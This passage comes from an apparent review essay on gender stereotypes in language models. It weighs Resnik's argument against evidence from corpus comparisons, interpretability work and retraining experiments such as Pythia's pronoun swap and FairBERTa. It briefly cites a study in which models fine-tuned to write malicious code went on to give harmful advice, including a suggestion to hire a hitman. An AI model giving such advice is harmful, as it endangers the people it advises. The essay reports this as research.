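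The formula captures prejudging well, but it handles occupational stereotypes badly. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 50% in general and 87.5% after "nurse". The divergence is 0.32 nats, so B is about 3.2. A model that stayed at 50% after "nurse" would have infinite bias by this definition, even though it doesn't show the stereotype.

Resnik then refines the definition for harmful bias by comparing the model's output with the output it would give if its representation of the input left out any information that is unacceptable to use. This is closer to the usual complaint about stereotypes. As printed, though, the formula again takes the inverse of the divergence, so a model that made no use of the forbidden information would get an infinite score. Removing the inverse makes the formula behave as the surrounding text suggests, with the neutral model scoring zero and the one that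 moves from 50% to 87.5% scoring 0.32.

The slip matters little, because Resnik says that his definition isn't definitive and that the argument doesn't depend on any particular account of harm. The argument does require someone to decide what information is unacceptable. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) objects to the word "bias" itself because it presupposes an unbiased position, and recommends asking instead what position a model takes and who is responsible for it. Resnik discusses an earlier version of this objection, that his conclusion is obvious because nobody has a neutral viewpoint. He is sympathetic to it and concludes that developers should state their reasoning about norms openly.

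### Why post-training might not remove it

Developers often try to correct harmful bias in post-training by training the model to give answers that human raters prefer. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, because without it the model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Resnik infers that developers face a trade-off, because changing the model enough to remove the stereotypes would also destroy useful things it learned in pretraining.

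The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as typical of this kind of training, but notes that the reference point is often a model already trained on example answers rather than the base model. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length, omits the penalty because such models move far from their starting point anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it for stability but periodically resets the reference to a recent version of the model. Neither method aims to reduce bias, so they show only that developers can choose how close a model stays to its pretrained version.

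Even where the penalty applies, it limits the total change rather than preserving any particular association. Moving the odds of "she" after "nurse" from seven to one to even incurs a penalty of 0.41 nats each time such a pronoun comes up, and a strong enough preference among the raters could outweigh that. The penalty makes stereotypes harder to remove in post-training, but not impossible.

Resnik's better reason for doubt is that nobody can see what post-training has changed inside the model. He cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write malicious code and found that they then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, including a suggestion to hire a hitman. If a narrow change can spread that far, developers can't be sure that correcting a model's pronouns has removed the associations behind them. He also points out that the raters are few compared with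 the people who wrote the corpus, that they have biases too, and that norms can change faster than companies release models.

### Whether text can teach the difference

Stephen Downes, who writes a blog about learning and technology, commented on the paper and questioned its central premise that language models have no way to tell statistical generalisations apart from patterns that come from meaning. Resnik concedes that he has no proof of it. He suggests that an existing proof about why models must hallucinate might be adapted, and asks critics for either a counter-argument or evidence.

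One counter-argument is that the training text also contains information about norms. Besides sentences in which "she" follows "nurse", a corpus includes dictionaries, style guides and complaints from male nurses whom patients have mistaken for visitors. To predict all of that well, a model has to learn something about which generalisations people use to define words and which they object to. However, most of the information about norms is in different sentences from the ones that carry the stereotype, and whether a model connects the two is an open question.

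Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) tested something close to the difference between Resnik's first two statements in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*. People agree that airplanes have wings and that airplanes have passengers, but they are much less willing to say that airplanes have passengers *because* they are airplanes. On a scale from −3 to 3, adding "because" lowered the average rating from 2.9 to 2.6 for wings and from 1.8 to 0.6 for passengers. The team used 208 such statements to test whether models separate the two kinds.

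Six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, mostly failed. They linked "airplanes" more closely to wings than to passengers, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common each property is. GPT-3.5 barely passed, and GPT-4 (2023) passed clearly. GPT-4's result counts against the claim that a learner of word statistics can't acquire the distinction. But the researchers measured the older models' internal representations, whereas they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings. Resnik says in advance that he won't accept answers to direct questions as evidence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been through post-training, so next-token prediction alone may not explain their success.

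Evidence from inside models is therefore more useful here. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had models work out a term from its description, and concluded that prediction alone can produce concepts with a definitional structure. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models, both base and post-trained. They found separate internal directions for moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, which lined up with people's labels for Reddit posts. The structure was already there after pretraining, and post-training altered parts of it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that drawing out a model's existing judgements led to fewer bias-related failures than simply prompting either the base or the chat version.

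These results are strong evidence that models learn something about norms from text. They don't show that a model marks its own link between "nurse" and "she" as one it shouldn't use, and the most direct evidence on that favours Resnik. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) compared gender that belongs to a word's meaning, as in "woman", with gender that comes from a stereotype, as in "nurse". It looked for circuits, which are sets of internal connections sufficient to reproduce most of a model's behaviour on a task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for inferring gender from stereotypes also worked well for inferring it from pronouns.

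Veloso and Schütze then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, but the probability of the correct answer for words that are gendered by definition also fell, from 91% to 80%. Before this, the model had been more confident about "woman" than about "nurse". That could reflect a grasp of meaning, but it could equally be because "she" follows "woman" more reliably in text. One would expect the same neurons to affect both kinds of prediction if the model learned stereotypes as weaker versions of definitions during pretraining. However, this overlap doesn't prove that a model is unable to tell the two apart, and larger models may separate them better.

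### Knowing an association without using it

Another objection is that even if the model learns the stereotype, this doesn't determine how it behaves. A model should know that most American nurses are women, since someone may ask, but it could still write "they" when a story leaves the nurse's gender open. Resnik's own refined definition allows for this, because it places the harm in the *use* of unacceptable information.

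The objection applies even to a base model. Some writers avoid assuming a nurse's gender, and a model that predicts human text accurately should continue their text the same way. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't require a model to reproduce the average writer's habits in every context.

Resnik agrees that prompts can induce less biased answers, but argues that good behaviour under direct questioning is weak evidence about a model's underlying biases. He cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models that described African Americans positively were still prejudiced against their dialect. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a similar discrepancy in Llama 3 70B. When asked directly whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and other negative things, the base model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the post-trained model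 8.1%. When the task was only to pair "black" and "white" with such words, the biased share rose from 64.1% in the base model to 91.4% in the post-trained model, where chance would be 50%.

That result is about race and may not carry over to gender. It does support Resnik's warning that correcting a problem in one place can leave it in another, or make it worse. The cause Sun and colleagues propose is less favourable to his argument. The post-trained model tended to read "black" and "white" as colours in the pairing task, so it didn't apply whatever it had learned about avoiding racial bias. When they made a smaller model represent the words as races, its biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This suggests that a model can represent race more strongly and behave with less bias, or the reverse.

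### What the argument establishes

If Resnik is right, his argument supports the claim that stereotypes are unavoidable in models trained on human text, but not the claim that the objective exaggerates them. He reasons about how faithfully a model reproduces its corpus, and a perfectly faithful model would produce stereotypes only as often as they appear there. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce bias during decoding, cites his conclusion and adds that models sometimes amplify the imbalances in their corpora. That may be true, but it needs evidence beyond Resnik's argument.

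The argument also depends on biased data. Resnik says it applies as long as training sets contain large quantities of human writing that contains human biases. If "he" and "she" were equally common after "nurse", and no indirect clue linked the job to women, the same objective would reward a model for giving the two words equal probability. His claim is therefore about both the data, which contain the stereotype, and the objective, which rewards the model for learning it and offers no reward for leaving it out.

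"Unavoidable" is too strong in one respect. In the example with a corpus rate of 70%, giving both pronouns equal probability raises the loss by only 0.082 nats per pronoun. If one token in a thousand were such a pronoun, a model's average loss would rise by less than 0.0001 nats per token. By Resnik's standard of quality, a model without that stereotype could therefore be almost as good as one with it. However, cross-entropy loss always pushes the model slightly toward the stereotype, and somebody has to specify which of the many patterns in the text training should counteract.

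Resnik's argument assumes a single general-purpose model, trained on a huge and largely unselected sample of human text, with no evidence from outside text to connect words to the world. He acknowledges that these assumptions could stop holding. Some current models already learn from pictures, though the image models that labelled most hairdressers male suggest that pictures alone don't solve the problem. Careful selection of the text is a more serious challenge to the argument, because it could remove the stereotype before the objective rewards the model for learning it. Resnik also admits that it was surprisingly hard to find systematic studies of actual harm from biased models, as opposed to tests showing that harm is possible.

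There seems to be no full published rebuttal so far, and the experiments that bear on his premises mostly had other purposes.

### Separating meaning from what contexts convey

Resnik proposes that models should distinguish a word's standing meaning, which stays stable over long periods, from what the word conveys in particular contexts. The standing meaning of "nurse" does not include gender. If a model stored the two separately, developers might be able to enforce rules against using certain kinds of information in certain kinds of inference. He doesn't propose returning to hand-written definitions, and he expects that models built this way might be less useful for a while.

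This is a direction for research, not yet a method. The paper contains no architecture, training procedure or test, and Resnik says it doesn't aim to propose specific solutions. To suggest that the distinction is workable, he cites a study of political speeches in which Card and colleagues detected dehumanising language about immigrants by finding contexts that conveyed non-human properties, such as those of vermin. But that study measured bias in text, and Resnik only conjectures that the same distinction could help prevent it in a model.

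The closest thing to a test of this argument comes from editing existing models. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to remove stereotyped gender from Llama models while preserving the gender in words such as "king" and "queen". They gave the method 219 occupations that people had labelled as stereotyped and 13 pairs of words with a real gender. In Llama 2 13B, the influence of stereotypes on the model's pronouns fell by about half, from 0.244 to 0.119 on their scale, but the influence of real gender also fell by about a third, from 0.322 to 0.206. Without the step meant to protect real gender, both fell further, to 0.098 and 0.159. The method therefore separated stereotypes from real gender to some extent, but people had to specify the distinction through the word lists.

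Standing meaning also can't fully account for the nurse example. It separates being a healthcare worker from wearing blue or wearing a dress, but it can't explain why wearing blue is a fair clue and wearing a dress often isn't, because neither is part of what "nurse" means. Explaining that takes a further judgement about norms, which may depend on the situation. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that a system interpreting social life sometimes has to take identity into account, because ignoring it can hide the structures that shape people's lives. Barring a model from connecting nursing with women would make it worse at explaining why the profession is underpaid.

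## Comparisons of model outputs with training text

In theory, a well-trained model's gender rates should match those in its training corpus. Researchers can test this by measuring both, but only for models whose training text is public. They also have to use comparable rules to count gender in both, because a difference in the rules can be mistaken for an effect of the model.

### Where the amplification measure comes from

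Most of these comparisons build on earlier work with photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained one program to name the activity in a picture and the person doing it, and another to list the objects in a picture along with the person's gender. For each activity or object o, they calculated the share that occurred with gender g:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

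Here c counts how often the two occur together. They calculated b from the human labels in the training set, then again from the program's labels for new pictures. Amplification is the second value of b minus the first, for whichever gender is the majority in the training set.

For the cooking pictures described earlier, women's share rose from 67% in the training set to 84% in the model's output, an amplification of 17 points. The average amplification was 5.0 points for activities and 3.6 for objects. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but those where one gender made up at least 70% of the training set examples shifted by 7.2 points on average.

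This measure partly separates amplification from a male default. A general drift towards men raises the score for activities that lean male and lowers it for those that lean female. These effects cancel only if the data contain similar numbers of each, but 86.6% of the objects leaned male.

The programs also had to output one label per picture, which can exaggerate a majority by itself. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, measured amplification in the activity data using both the program's probabilities and its final labels. Amplification averaged 9.7 points in the labels but only 3.2 in the probabilities. After they adjusted the probabilities to remove their amplification, the labels still showed 6.7 points, so most of the effect probably came from reducing the probabilities to a single label.

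The 3.2 points in the probabilities are more relevant to language models. The program was trained with a version of cross-entropy loss, which should have led it to match the training rates. Jia and colleagues noticed that its probabilities became more extreme as it overfitted, or fitted its training pictures too closely to do well on new ones. They suspect that overfitting was a main cause but leave the question open. If they are right, the effect should be weaker in language models, which see most of their text only once.

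### Dolma and OLMo 7B

The most direct comparison for a language model is Thaler and colleagues' study of OLMo 7B, which first appeared in 2024 and was published in 2026. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma that mentioned it. In the sentences that named the occupation, they counted words for men, such as "he" and "husband", and words for women. Of the 28 occupations that leaned female, "homemaker" leaned most strongly, at 84.8%.

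They then generated over 3 million texts about the same occupations, roughly a million from each of three versions of OLMo 7B. Of the 23 prompts, 13 were neutral and 10 described the worker as good or bad at the job. The base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the carpenter", while the two post-trained versions answered requests to describe a person. They also tried four decoding rules.

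Thaler and colleagues summarised the results by measuring how far each gender split was from even. With two genders, this distance is the gap between women's share and 50%, so a split of 75 to 25 scores 0.25.

| Text | Average distance from an even split | Average change in women's share from Dolma (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 0.25 | – |
| OLMo 7B base model | 0.35 | −8.5 |
| After training on example answers | 0.21 | +10.5 |
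| Final version, after preference training | 0.25 | +27.1 |

The base model's texts were further from an even split between women and men than its training corpus, Dolma, and women were less common in the model's texts. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplified the bias in its training data. Occupations with more women in Dolma also tended to have more women in the model's texts, whichever prompt or decoding rule the researchers used.

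The final version has the same average distance from an even gender split as the corpus, but this distance is the same whichever gender is in the majority, so the final version could match it without returning to the corpus rates. Women were about 19% of the architects and engineers in Dolma and about 70% in the final version's texts. Some of the difference between the versions could also come from the prompts, since a request to describe a specific person differs from an unfinished sentence.

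### Stereotype exaggeration or male default

The base model may be further from an even split because it exaggerated each occupation's stereotype or because it shifted towards men in general. The results by sector help to separate these explanations. The table's approximate shares for Dolma are calculated from the distances and changes that Thaler and colleagues report.

| Sector | Women's share in Dolma | Change in the base model (points) |
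|---|---|---|
| Construction | About 13% | −7.3 |
| Installation and repair | About 23% | −14.1 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | About 29% | −15.7 |
| Office support | About 40% | −3.0 |
| Healthcare practitioners | About 41% | −12.6 |
| Healthcare support | About 50% | −2.2 |
| Cleaning | About 52% | +2.7 |
| Personal care | About 58% | −5.6 |

Of the 22 sectors, 19 leaned male in Dolma, and women's share fell in all 19. Both explanations predict this, even for office support, which leaned male overall in Dolma despite including secretaries and receptionists.

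Only sectors that are at least 50% women can be used to distinguish between the explanations. If the model had exaggerated the associations in its corpus, women's share should have risen in personal care, which includes hairdressers and nannies, but it fell to a little over half. In cleaning, the share changed in the direction that exaggeration predicts. As in personal care, women's share fell in healthcare support, but it started too close to half for exaggeration to predict a change in either direction. These results suggest some drift towards men, but the three sectors together contain only 12 occupations.

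Sector figures also combine jobs with different gender balances. Cleaning is almost evenly split because it groups homemakers, who are mostly women in Dolma, with jobs that lean male. A better test would look separately at the 28 occupations that leaned female in the corpus. In the model's outputs, a male default would lower women's share of most of these occupations, and exaggeration of the corpus's skew would raise it.

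Next-token prediction does not always skew a model towards men. The base models of OLMo 7B and OLMo 3 were both trained this way. In most occupations, OLMo 7B gave women a smaller share than American labour statistics do, whereas Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3 gave them a larger share in nearly all of 84 occupations. The two studies used different prompts, and the models learned from different corpora, so the comparison can't identify the cause of the difference.

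### Two ways of counting gender

A further problem with comparing Dolma and OLMo 7B is that Thaler and colleagues counted gender differently in the two. In Dolma, they counted every gendered word in a sentence that named the occupation, even if the sentence contained both male and female words. In the model's output, they counted a text only if all its gendered words were of one gender.

Discarding mixed texts can make a majority look larger. Suppose a model's gendered words are 70% male and each text contains three of them, chosen independently. All three are male in 34.3% of texts (0.7³) and female in 2.7% (0.3³). The other 63% are mixed, so the researchers would discard them. Of the texts they kept, 93% would be male, compared with 70% of the model's gendered words.

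| Gendered words per text | Texts kept | Male share of the texts kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | 58% | 84% |
| 3 | 37% | 93% |
| 5 | 17% | 99% |

The filter could meaningfully affect this comparison. The average distance corresponds to a 75–25 split in Dolma and an 85–15 split in the base model. If each text had two independent gendered words, the filter alone would raise a 75% majority to 90%.

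Real texts are less affected, because their gendered words aren't independent. A story that calls a carpenter "he" will usually go on to use "his" and "him" for the same person. If every gendered word in a text referred to one worker, the filter would discard nothing and the two male shares would be equal. But longer texts often mention a wife, a mother or a customer, and the filter would discard a text about a male carpenter and his wife.

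The corpus count may also make occupations look less skewed than they are. In "the nurse told him to sit down", the word "him" refers to a patient, but it is counted as a male reference to the nurse. Such sentences bring every occupation's ratio of male to female words closer to the ratio in the whole corpus.

This is a possible artefact, but nobody has shown that it explains the result. It also can't explain the whole result, because the filter strengthens female majorities as well as male ones, but women's share fell in personal care. Researchers could test this by applying the same rule to the model outputs and the training text, for example by discarding mixed passages from Dolma too.

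### Prompts that differ from the training text

Even with identical counting rules, the contexts in the corpus may differ from those in the prompts. The clearest demonstration comes from a study of image generation, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023). It examined Stable Diffusion, which creates pictures from written descriptions and was trained on public collections of captioned images. For each of 62 occupations, the researchers generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the gender split in these pictures with the split in training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation.

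An initial comparison with the full set of training images suggested that the model amplified the skew by 12.57 points. But almost 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, which the prompts never did. Caption writers were more likely to state gender when it was unexpected, specifying it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. The full set therefore included many women whose captions marked them as exceptions, while the prompts asked only for a mechanic.

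Seshadri and colleagues then made the training captions and the prompts more alike, and the apparent amplification shrank.

| Comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

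The last figure is low partly because many of those captions state a gender, which the model followed 98% of the time. For those that didn't, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the model added and about a sixth of the original figure.

The researchers also excluded occupations whose majority gender differed between the training images and the generated images. This may have removed some signs of a male default, such as a job with mostly women in the training images and mostly men in the generated images.

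Image generators learn by a different objective from language models, so these numbers don't transfer, but the same measurement problem arises in text because writers also mark exceptions, as in "male nurse" or "female engineer". Cross-entropy loss trains a model to match the frequencies of the words that follow each context. The model's output after "The nurse went to" should therefore be compared with the share of women among nurses whose gender the writer hasn't yet revealed. That share may be higher than the share among all nurses in the corpus, since some of the men have already been introduced as male nurses.

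Thaler and colleagues counted gender-marked and unmarked mentions together in Dolma, but their prompts left gender open. A base model that matched the corpus perfectly in every context could therefore appear to amplify its stereotypes. Correcting for this would require searching Dolma for passages that resemble the prompts and measuring which gender follows.

### Sentences without gender-linked words

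If models only reflected the associations in their corpora, one might expect them to have no preference between "he" and "she" when a sentence contains nothing linked to either gender. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tested this with 28 models. They used the Pile, a public corpus from which several of the models had learned, to score how strongly each word is associated with a gender:

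δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. The team picked 500 words with scores near zero, had ChatGPT write sentences using them, and removed any sentence containing a word with a strong score. One example is "We appreciate that he's here", which works equally well with "she". Six people checked samples and, on average, judged 97% of the sentences neutral.

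Belem and colleagues counted a model as neutral on a sentence if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. Across the test sets, models were neutral on only about 9 to 41% of sentences. On the set with the shortest sentences, removing the remaining words with weaker gender links changed the results by less than 1.5 points. The researchers suggest that the models' preferences for one version may not be a simple effect of the pretraining data.

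However, a word with a score of zero can still occur more often with one pronoun than the other. The score is the logarithm of p(w | "she") / p(w | "he"), which compares how common the word is near each pronoun and so cancels out how common the pronouns themselves are. If a corpus contains "he" twice as often as "she", a word with a score of zero occurs near "he" twice as often as near "she". A model that copied this ratio would make "he" twice as probable as "she" and would fail the test, even though it added no skew beyond what was in its data.

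That can explain a preference for "he", but many of the models preferred "she", so the results don't fit a uniform male default. In the set with the shortest sentences, Pythia 12B and GPT-J, both trained on the Pile, favoured "she" more often than "he", by 21 and 13 percentage points. OLMo 7B favoured "she" by 48 points and Mixtral favoured "he" by 52. On filtered sentences from two established tests about occupations, all the models favoured "he", the larger ones by more than 40 points.

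The training data could still explain the models' pronoun preferences. The study's filter checks each word separately, so a sentence that passes may still contain several weak cues that favour the same pronoun. Whole phrases can also have a gender association that their separate words lack. Word counts from the Pile only approximate the training data of models that weren't trained on it. The study shows that models have pronoun preferences that simple word counts fail to predict, but not that the training process created them.

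### General patterns and individual words

A model might also learn that masculine forms are common overall without learning the exact ratio for each word. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, looked for this in systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. Those languages often require a gendered form where English doesn't, so a system translating "I have become a student" into Italian must choose between the feminine "diventata" and the masculine "diventato".

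The systems had all learned from one public dataset, so Conti and colleagues could compare how often each masculine and feminine form appeared in it with the form the system chose. On average, masculine forms made up 68 to 71% of occurrences. But when the main system chose a feminine form, that form was the rarer of the word's two forms in 86 to 92% of cases, depending on the language. They conclude that the systems learned a general prevalence of masculine forms and didn't simply repeat each word's ratio of masculine to feminine forms.

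The high proportion of rare forms is less surprising given that the systems' input included the speaker's voice. A good predictor should depart from a word's overall ratio when it has a better clue. If a woman says that she has become a student, "diventata" is the right translation, however rare it is in the data. The main system chose the correct form for 77 to 81% of the feminine words and over 91% of the masculine ones.

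A second experiment is more informative because it removed that clue. The researchers replaced the system's representation of the audio with zeros, leaving only the part that predicts the next word of the translation. Without the voice, the main system gave masculine forms an average probability of 74 to 81%, above their share in the training data. Conformer systems, which have a different design, gave them 63 to 64%, somewhat below the masculine share of 68 to 72% in the training data for the words they used.

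The same dataset and the same kind of loss produced an apparent amplification in one design and a softening in the other, which is hard to explain if cross-entropy loss always exaggerates. But the systems also differed in the number of languages they handled, with several for the main system and only one for each Conformer. The systems weren't trained on inputs of zeros, so their behaviour without audio may not show exactly what they had learned about the language. The corpus counts also include every use of a form, whereas the test words all refer to the speaker.

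### Labour statistics as a substitute

Many studies compare models with labour statistics rather than with their training text, because that text is secret. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* compared four models' readings of ambiguous pronouns, in sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine each job seems.

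For sentences with "he", the models' choices had a rank correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings and 0.50 with the labour statistics, where 1 means an identical order. For "she", the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. The researchers report that the models amplified stereotypes about women's jobs beyond both the ratings and the statistics.

It would make sense for models that learn from text to match people's beliefs more closely than employment statistics, since people write what they believe as well as what is true. But a closer match doesn't show whether training strengthened those beliefs. If women were 87% of nurses in the workforce but 70% in the corpus, a model that copied the corpus exactly would differ from the labour statistics, and a model that produced 80% would still fall short of them despite amplifying the corpus. As Seshadri and colleagues point out, a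 comparison with real-world statistics measures the combined effect of the data and the model.

The pronoun task adds another difficulty because its results measure something different from the share of women in a job. If 90% of nurses and 45% of doctors are women, and the nurse and the doctor are equally likely to be the person who was late, "she" refers to the nurse with a probability of two-thirds (0.90 / 1.35). A model that always gave the more likely answer would choose the nurse every time. Neither 67% nor 100% should be expected to match the 90% in the labour statistics, so a gap between either figure and that 90% isn't evidence of amplification.

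### What correlation with a corpus can show

Occupations with more women in Dolma tend to have more women in the output of OLMo 7B's base model, so the model's gender associations have some connection to the training text. Thaler and colleagues found only a low to moderate correlation for the post-trained versions, which is evidence that something after pretraining changed their gender rates.

But a correlation doesn't measure how strong the model's associations are. In the following invented example, the gender rates of all four models correlate perfectly with the corpus across four occupations.

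| Women's share in the corpus | Exact copy | Exaggeration | Softening | Drift towards men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 45% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 55% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 95% | 65% | 70% |

To distinguish these models, researchers need the line that relates the output to the corpus. A slope above 1 indicates exaggeration and a slope below 1 indicates softening, while a line parallel to the one for exact copying but below it indicates a drift towards men. Jia and colleagues drew such lines for their image labels and found slopes above 1. For a language model, though, the slope is only as reliable as the counts used to calculate it. Discarding texts with mixed genders or comparing unmarked prompts with a corpus full of marked exceptions would make it steeper.

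A correlation also cannot establish which text caused a stereotype. Construction is heavily male both in Dolma and in the American workforce, so the outputs of a model trained on Dolma will also correlate with labour statistics and with other corpora it was not trained on. To find out whether a particular skew in the text causes the one in the model, researchers have to change the text and retrain the model.

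## Experiments that change the data and keep the objective

Retraining can show causation because researchers control what differs between two models. If they train the same model twice on the same text in the same order, changing only the pronouns the second time, any difference between the two models must come from the pronouns or from chance, such as the random numbers used to start training. Comparing a finished model with its corpus lacks this control because there is no second model trained on altered text.

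Researchers mostly lacked the means to change a language model's training data while keeping its objective until Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released *Pythia* (2023), a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All of them learned by next-token prediction from the Pile, in the same order, and the team published 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training. Anyone can resume training from a saved copy with different text. Comparing two separate datasets would change many things at once, and the team notes that even the order of the text may affect a model's bias.

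### Swapping pronouns late in training

Biderman and colleagues reran the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7% of the total, for four of the models. They used the same text as in the original training but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did this with the last 63 billion tokens, or 21% of training.

The team used two tests. WinoBias contains sentences about people in stereotyped occupations, and the team turned these sentences into questions. After "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were", the model had to choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means that the model always gave the stereotyped answer, and 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of similar sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the percentage of pairs in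 which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence. The paper plots the scores instead of listing them, so the table gives only the direction of each change.

| Parameters | Text altered | WinoBias | CrowS-Pairs, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | Last 7% | Fell | Fell |
| 410 million | Last 7% | Fell | Fell |
| 1.4 billion | Last 7%; in another run, last 21% | Fell in both runs | Fell in both runs |
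| 6.9 billion | Last 7% | Fell below 0.5 | Fell, more than in the small models |

The models' accuracy on a general reading test hardly changed. The larger models showed less stereotyping than the smaller ones on WinoBias but more on CrowS-Pairs, and the team explained the two results differently.

A general drift towards feminine words doesn't fully explain the reversal in the largest model. If half the occupations in the questions were stereotypically female, a model that always answered "her" would score 0.5. To score lower, a model has to answer "her" more often for stereotypically male occupations than for stereotypically female ones. The reversal may have occurred because the swap altered only sentences with masculine pronouns, which are more common around stereotypically male jobs.

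The reversal also suggests that text seen late in training affects the model more than its share of the data would predict. Suppose "she" makes up 10% of the pronouns for some job, and the swap raises this to 100% in the last 7% of the text. "She" would still make up only 16.3% over the whole run, so a model that matched this average would be strongly stereotyped. The average gender rate in a corpus may therefore be a poor baseline for a model whose final stretch of text differed from the rest.

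Pythia's models are small and old by current standards, but a later experiment found a similar effect in a newer model family. *Rewriting History* (2025) took models at intermediate stages of pretraining and swapped the gender of pronouns in pretraining documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. It measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. This difference shrank in both model sizes tested, for both male- and female-typed professions. The smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, had the stronger bias and the larger reduction, whereas in Pythia the effect was greater in the larger models.

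Both experiments show that the pronouns in the text are a cause of the stereotype. The stereotype weakened or reversed even though the objective stayed the same.

### How counterfactual data augmentation works

Pythia's swap removed all masculine pronouns from the text, so "she" dominated throughout. Counterfactual data augmentation instead aims to balance the text by adding a copy of each gendered sentence with its gendered words exchanged. For "The nurse said that she was tired", a program adds "The nurse said that he was tired".

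*FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for this kind of work, distinguishes a two-sided version, which keeps the original sentence, from a one-sided version, which discards it. The difference matters in the earlier example, where "she" follows a context 700 times and "he" follows it 300 times.

| Change to the text | "She" | "He" | Share of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Masculine pronouns become feminine, as in Pythia | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
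| Every sentence swapped, originals discarded | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Every sentence swapped, originals kept | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Replacing every sentence with its gender-swapped version only reverses the stereotype. Keeping both versions gives an even gender split whatever the original ratio was, so researchers don't have to measure the skew for each occupation first. However, it makes the corpus larger and adds many near-duplicates.

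Swapping gendered words correctly is also difficult, because "her" sometimes corresponds to "his" and sometimes to "him". In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) show that an existing tool produced "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek". They paid people to rewrite 98,583 short texts so that a person in each had a different gender, race or age, then trained a model on these examples to make such changes automatically. The model can change a name and every later reference to the same person. They designed it to leave words such as "surgeon" and "pink" unchanged, because they wanted to break the statistical links between such words and gender.

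Researchers rewrote the training corpus of RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learns by filling in hidden words, and trained a new version, FairBERTa, on the result. The rewritten texts replaced the originals, so the corpus stayed the same size.

| Gender test | RoBERTa, 16 GB of text | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias (lower is fairer) | 36.1% | 19.9% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
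| CrowS-Pairs (50% is fairest) | 52.3% | 51.9% | 55.0% | 51.5% |

HolisticBias measures how often a model treats two descriptions of people significantly differently in otherwise identical sentences. Rewriting reduced bias on this test much more with the 16 GB corpus than with the 160 GB corpus. It reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs more with the 160 GB corpus, though the model trained on 16 GB had little bias left to remove. The 16 GB comparison is cleaner because Qian and colleagues trained both models themselves, whereas for 160 GB they used the RoBERTa that other researchers had already released. FairBERTa did about as well as RoBERTa on ordinary language tasks.

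The rewriting also didn't produce an even split for each occupation. The procedure replaces a person's gender with one chosen at random from the other options, including non-binary. Applied to every sentence in the example above, it would turn 700 "she" and 300 "he" into about 150 "she", 350 "he" and 500 neutral pronouns. The real effect was milder, because actual texts mention several people and the procedure changes only one. FairBERTa's scores are best read as the result of weakened associations rather than a balanced corpus.

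### A cheap test with a control

Adding swapped copies balances gender but also repeats a lot of text. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery separated these two effects in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (January 2026). This was feasible because they used small models of the kind researchers build for the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good models on about as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. One training run took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, the 2018 model that theirs resembles.

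The corpus has 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, speech to children, Wikipedia and similar material. Male terms make up 2.07% of it and female terms 1.03%. This imbalance is larger than in the team's reconstruction of BERT's corpus, where the figures are 1.83% and 1.30%. Trhlik and colleagues measured bias by averaging the scores from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar test of whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped continuations.

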